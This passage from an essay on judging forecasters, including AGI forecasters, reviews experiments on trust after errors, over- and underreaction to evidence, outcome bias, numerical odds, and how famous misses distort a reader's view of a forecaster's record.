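A third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned who got feedback. It ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up the right answer after talking to a model with a perfect record, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. Readers of AGI predictions are in much the same position as the students who got no feedback. They may hear a forecaster argue well for years before any prediction resolves, so they have to judge the forecaster by the arguments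 instead of a record.

In a fourth experiment, other participants took the place of the model in some conversations, and everyone got feedback. Having a perfect record instead of a half-right one raised the model's success rate from 55% to 90%, but raised human advisers' success rate only from 45% to 51%. The human groups were small, so the true effect for human advisers could be anywhere from a 12-point drop to a 24-point rise. Knowing that the adviser was human probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers never told participants who the adviser was, and about half of those with a human adviser guessed that it was an AI. A good record may help only an adviser who can also argue well.

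Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied errors that are caught in time. They had 157 people plan a university course schedule with a human adviser, who in some groups overlooked an invalid course. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI to check the schedule, and others had an AI monitoring them automatically. Every final schedule was correct. Participants still trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to use the adviser again, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it.

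Some loss of trust was reasonable, since a corrected error is still evidence about the person who made it. But the decision to use the service again should depend more on the final schedule. The type of AI support made no significant difference, but with about 26 people in each of six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If readers treat forecasters the same way, a forecaster who publishes a correction will lose trust for the error and gain little for finding it, which is a reason not to disclose mistakes.

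### Weak and strong evidence

The correct Bayesian answer is easier to calculate for card draws than for conversations. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two equally likely decks. They varied the proportions of suits in the decks and asked people how likely each deck was after they saw one card from the chosen deck. If one deck has 60% diamonds and the other 40%, drawing a diamond makes the first deck 60% likely.

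People changed their estimates too much when the correct answer was below 60% and too little when it was above about 67%. The estimated crossover was 64%, or a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 1. People treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. On average, they responded as if *S*, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, were 0.88 × *S*^0.76.

The table applies this formula to a single miss, again assuming that an overconfident forecaster misses 30% of the time and that the observer starts out 80% sure the forecaster is calibrated.

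| Probability stated | Correct ratio for overconfidence | Ratio people would act on | Correct belief in calibration | Belief people would reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 73% | 72% |
| 90% | 3 | 2.6 | 57% | 61% |
| 95% | 6 | 3.9 | 40% | 50% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.3 | 12% | 30% |

By this estimate, people react about correctly when an 80% forecast misses and much too mildly when a 99% forecast misses. The figures are only a guide, because the experiment started people at 50% instead of 80% and its strongest evidence had a ratio of about 20 to 1.

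The same miss can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. The Olympiad result was nearly 4 to 1 evidence that Christiano's forecast was overconfident, but after discounts for haste and remoteness it favoured Yudkowsky's wider view of AI by only about 1.2 to 1. By the card experiment's formula, people would underreact to the evidence about Christiano's calibration and overreact in the wider dispute, moving from 50–50 to 56–44 when 54–46 is right. One such overreaction is harmless, but someone who reads AI news every day constantly receives weak evidence, and their opinions will swing too much.

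Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where more money was at stake. In markets for more than 20,000 sporting events and for options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little as it approached. This evidence is less direct than that from the card experiment because they used time to resolution as a proxy for the strength of the news. It still suggests that people will revise distant AGI dates too readily after a surprising test score, and revise too little when a question is about to resolve.

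People also make errors because they attend too much to how extreme evidence looks, compared with how much of it there is. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky showed this in 1992, and called the two properties "strength" and "weight". Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and nobody knows which side. After three heads in three tosses, the probability that the coin favours heads is 77%. The probability is the same after 18 heads in 33 tosses, although that result looks much less convincing.

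The same mistake is easy to make with forecasters' records. If similar forecasters are right 60% of the time and *k* is 27, a forecaster whose only resolved prediction failed has an expected hit rate of 58%, while one who was right 45 times in 100 has an expected hit rate of 48%. An observer should worry more about the second forecaster, even though the first one's record of zero out of one looks worse.

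A forecaster may also not regain all the trust it lost over an apparent miss if judges later discover that the miss was a grading error. Augenblick and colleagues cite experiments by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis in which people underreacted to strong evidence and underreacted even more when that evidence was withdrawn.

### Bad outcomes and stated odds

People also judge decisions by results that nobody could have known in advance. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decides to operate on a man with heart disease, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants who read that the man survived rated the decision more highly than those who read that he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

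That is a clear error, because the participants knew everything relevant that the doctor knew. Someone judging an AI forecaster usually doesn't know what a forecast was based on, so the outcome is legitimate evidence about whether the reasoning was good. The more of its reasoning a forecaster publishes, the less an observer needs to infer from one result.

Stating numerical odds seems to protect a forecaster from some of the unfair blame for a miss. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark tested this in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, using forecasts of geological events. When an unlikely event happened, forecasters who had given only a number, either a single figure or a range, lost less credibility than those who had used words alone or words with numbers. A likely reason is that many people take "unlikely" to mean "it won't happen", whereas a 20% chance allows for it.

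In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had participants manage a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and seeing the probability reduced this reluctance.

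Both studies concern natural hazards, where people expect some uncertainty and don't suspect the forecaster of promoting a cause. Giving a numerical probability may do less to preserve trust in an AI forecaster after a miss, and it should not help a forecaster who said 99% and was wrong.

### How a famous miss misleads

Participants in most of these experiments saw a forecaster's results one after another. Outside the laboratory, people mainly hear about results that somebody thought worth repeating. A miss that became famous because it was striking was not randomly selected from the forecaster's record.

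Suppose two forecasters each make 20 independent predictions at 90% confidence. Each has 18 hits and 2 misses, and one of the misses becomes famous. A typical reader learns of 5% of the hits and 10% of the ordinary misses, but always learns of the famous one.

| | Forecaster with no famous miss | Forecaster with one famous miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Hits the reader hears about, on average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
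| Misses the reader hears about, on average | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Misses as a share of what the reader hears | 18% | 55% |

The two forecasters have equal records, but one seems about three times as likely to be wrong. The other also seems less accurate than it is, because misses get more attention than hits.

An observer who is 80% sure that the second forecaster is calibrated will lower that belief to 57% if they treat the famous miss as the result of one randomly chosen prediction. But a calibrated forecaster has an 88% chance of at least one miss in 20 such predictions, and an overconfident one is almost certain to have one. If any miss would have become famous, hearing about this one should lower the belief only to 78%. Looking up the full record should then raise it to 98%, because an overconfident forecaster would have missed about six times.

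People who publish more predictions are more likely to have a famous miss. If each miss has a 5% chance of becoming famous, someone who makes 100 predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, has a 39% chance of at least one famous miss. Someone equally good who makes five has about a 2.5% chance.

Selective attention can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Dietvorst and colleagues recall the praise for Nate Silver's election model after it called all 50 states correctly in 2012. Many of those states were never in doubt, and state results are correlated, so the perfect score was much weaker evidence of skill than 50 independent successes would have been. An observer can avoid both distortions by choosing which predictions to check before learning how they turned out, for example by checking everything the forecaster published in one year.

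### When a sharp loss of trust is right

A miss that a competent forecaster could easily have made should change trust only slightly, but some mistakes are not of this kind. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Participants relied less on algorithms after seeing them make such mistakes, though giving participants more expertise weakened the effect.

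The reaction can be good Bayesian reasoning. If sound forecasters make a blatant mistake in 1 forecast in 200 and unsound ones in 1 in 10, one such mistake favours unsoundness by 20 to 1. An observer who was 80% sure that the forecaster was sound should then be 17% sure. Blatant mistakes by AI forecasters include confusing two tests with similar names and publishing a trend that implies a score above 100%. Readers can spot such errors before the forecast resolves. A faulty method also affects every forecast that relies on it. The ratio may be lower for language models, which sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

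Dishonesty justifies a larger drop in trust than an honest error because it also undermines the earlier successes. Suppose a forecaster shows 20 hits and no misses, similar forecasters are right 60% of the time, and *k* is 27. The expected hit rate is 77%. If the forecaster turns out to have deleted failed predictions, the 20 hits are almost worthless as evidence, and the estimate should fall by at least 17 points, to 60% or lower, even though no new forecast has failed. Students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues could not tell deception from error by talking to the adviser, so an observer should look for firmer evidence, such as archived copies that differ from the current page.

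High stakes can also justify a sharp change in behaviour after a small change in belief. Suppose acting on a forecast gains $1 if it is right and loses $20 if it is wrong. Acting pays only if the forecast has more than about a 95% chance of being right. If one miss lowers that chance from 96% to 94%, the observer should stop acting on such forecasts. An outsider who sees only the change in behaviour may think the observer overreacted, even though the observer's trust fell by only two percentage points.

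The same reasoning can be grounds to keep listening to a forecaster who has been wrong. A $1 precaution that prevents a $20 loss is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. If a forecaster warns of a 10% risk each year, the loss won't happen in most years. Even if several years without a loss lead an observer to lower the estimate to 7%, the precaution is still worth buying.
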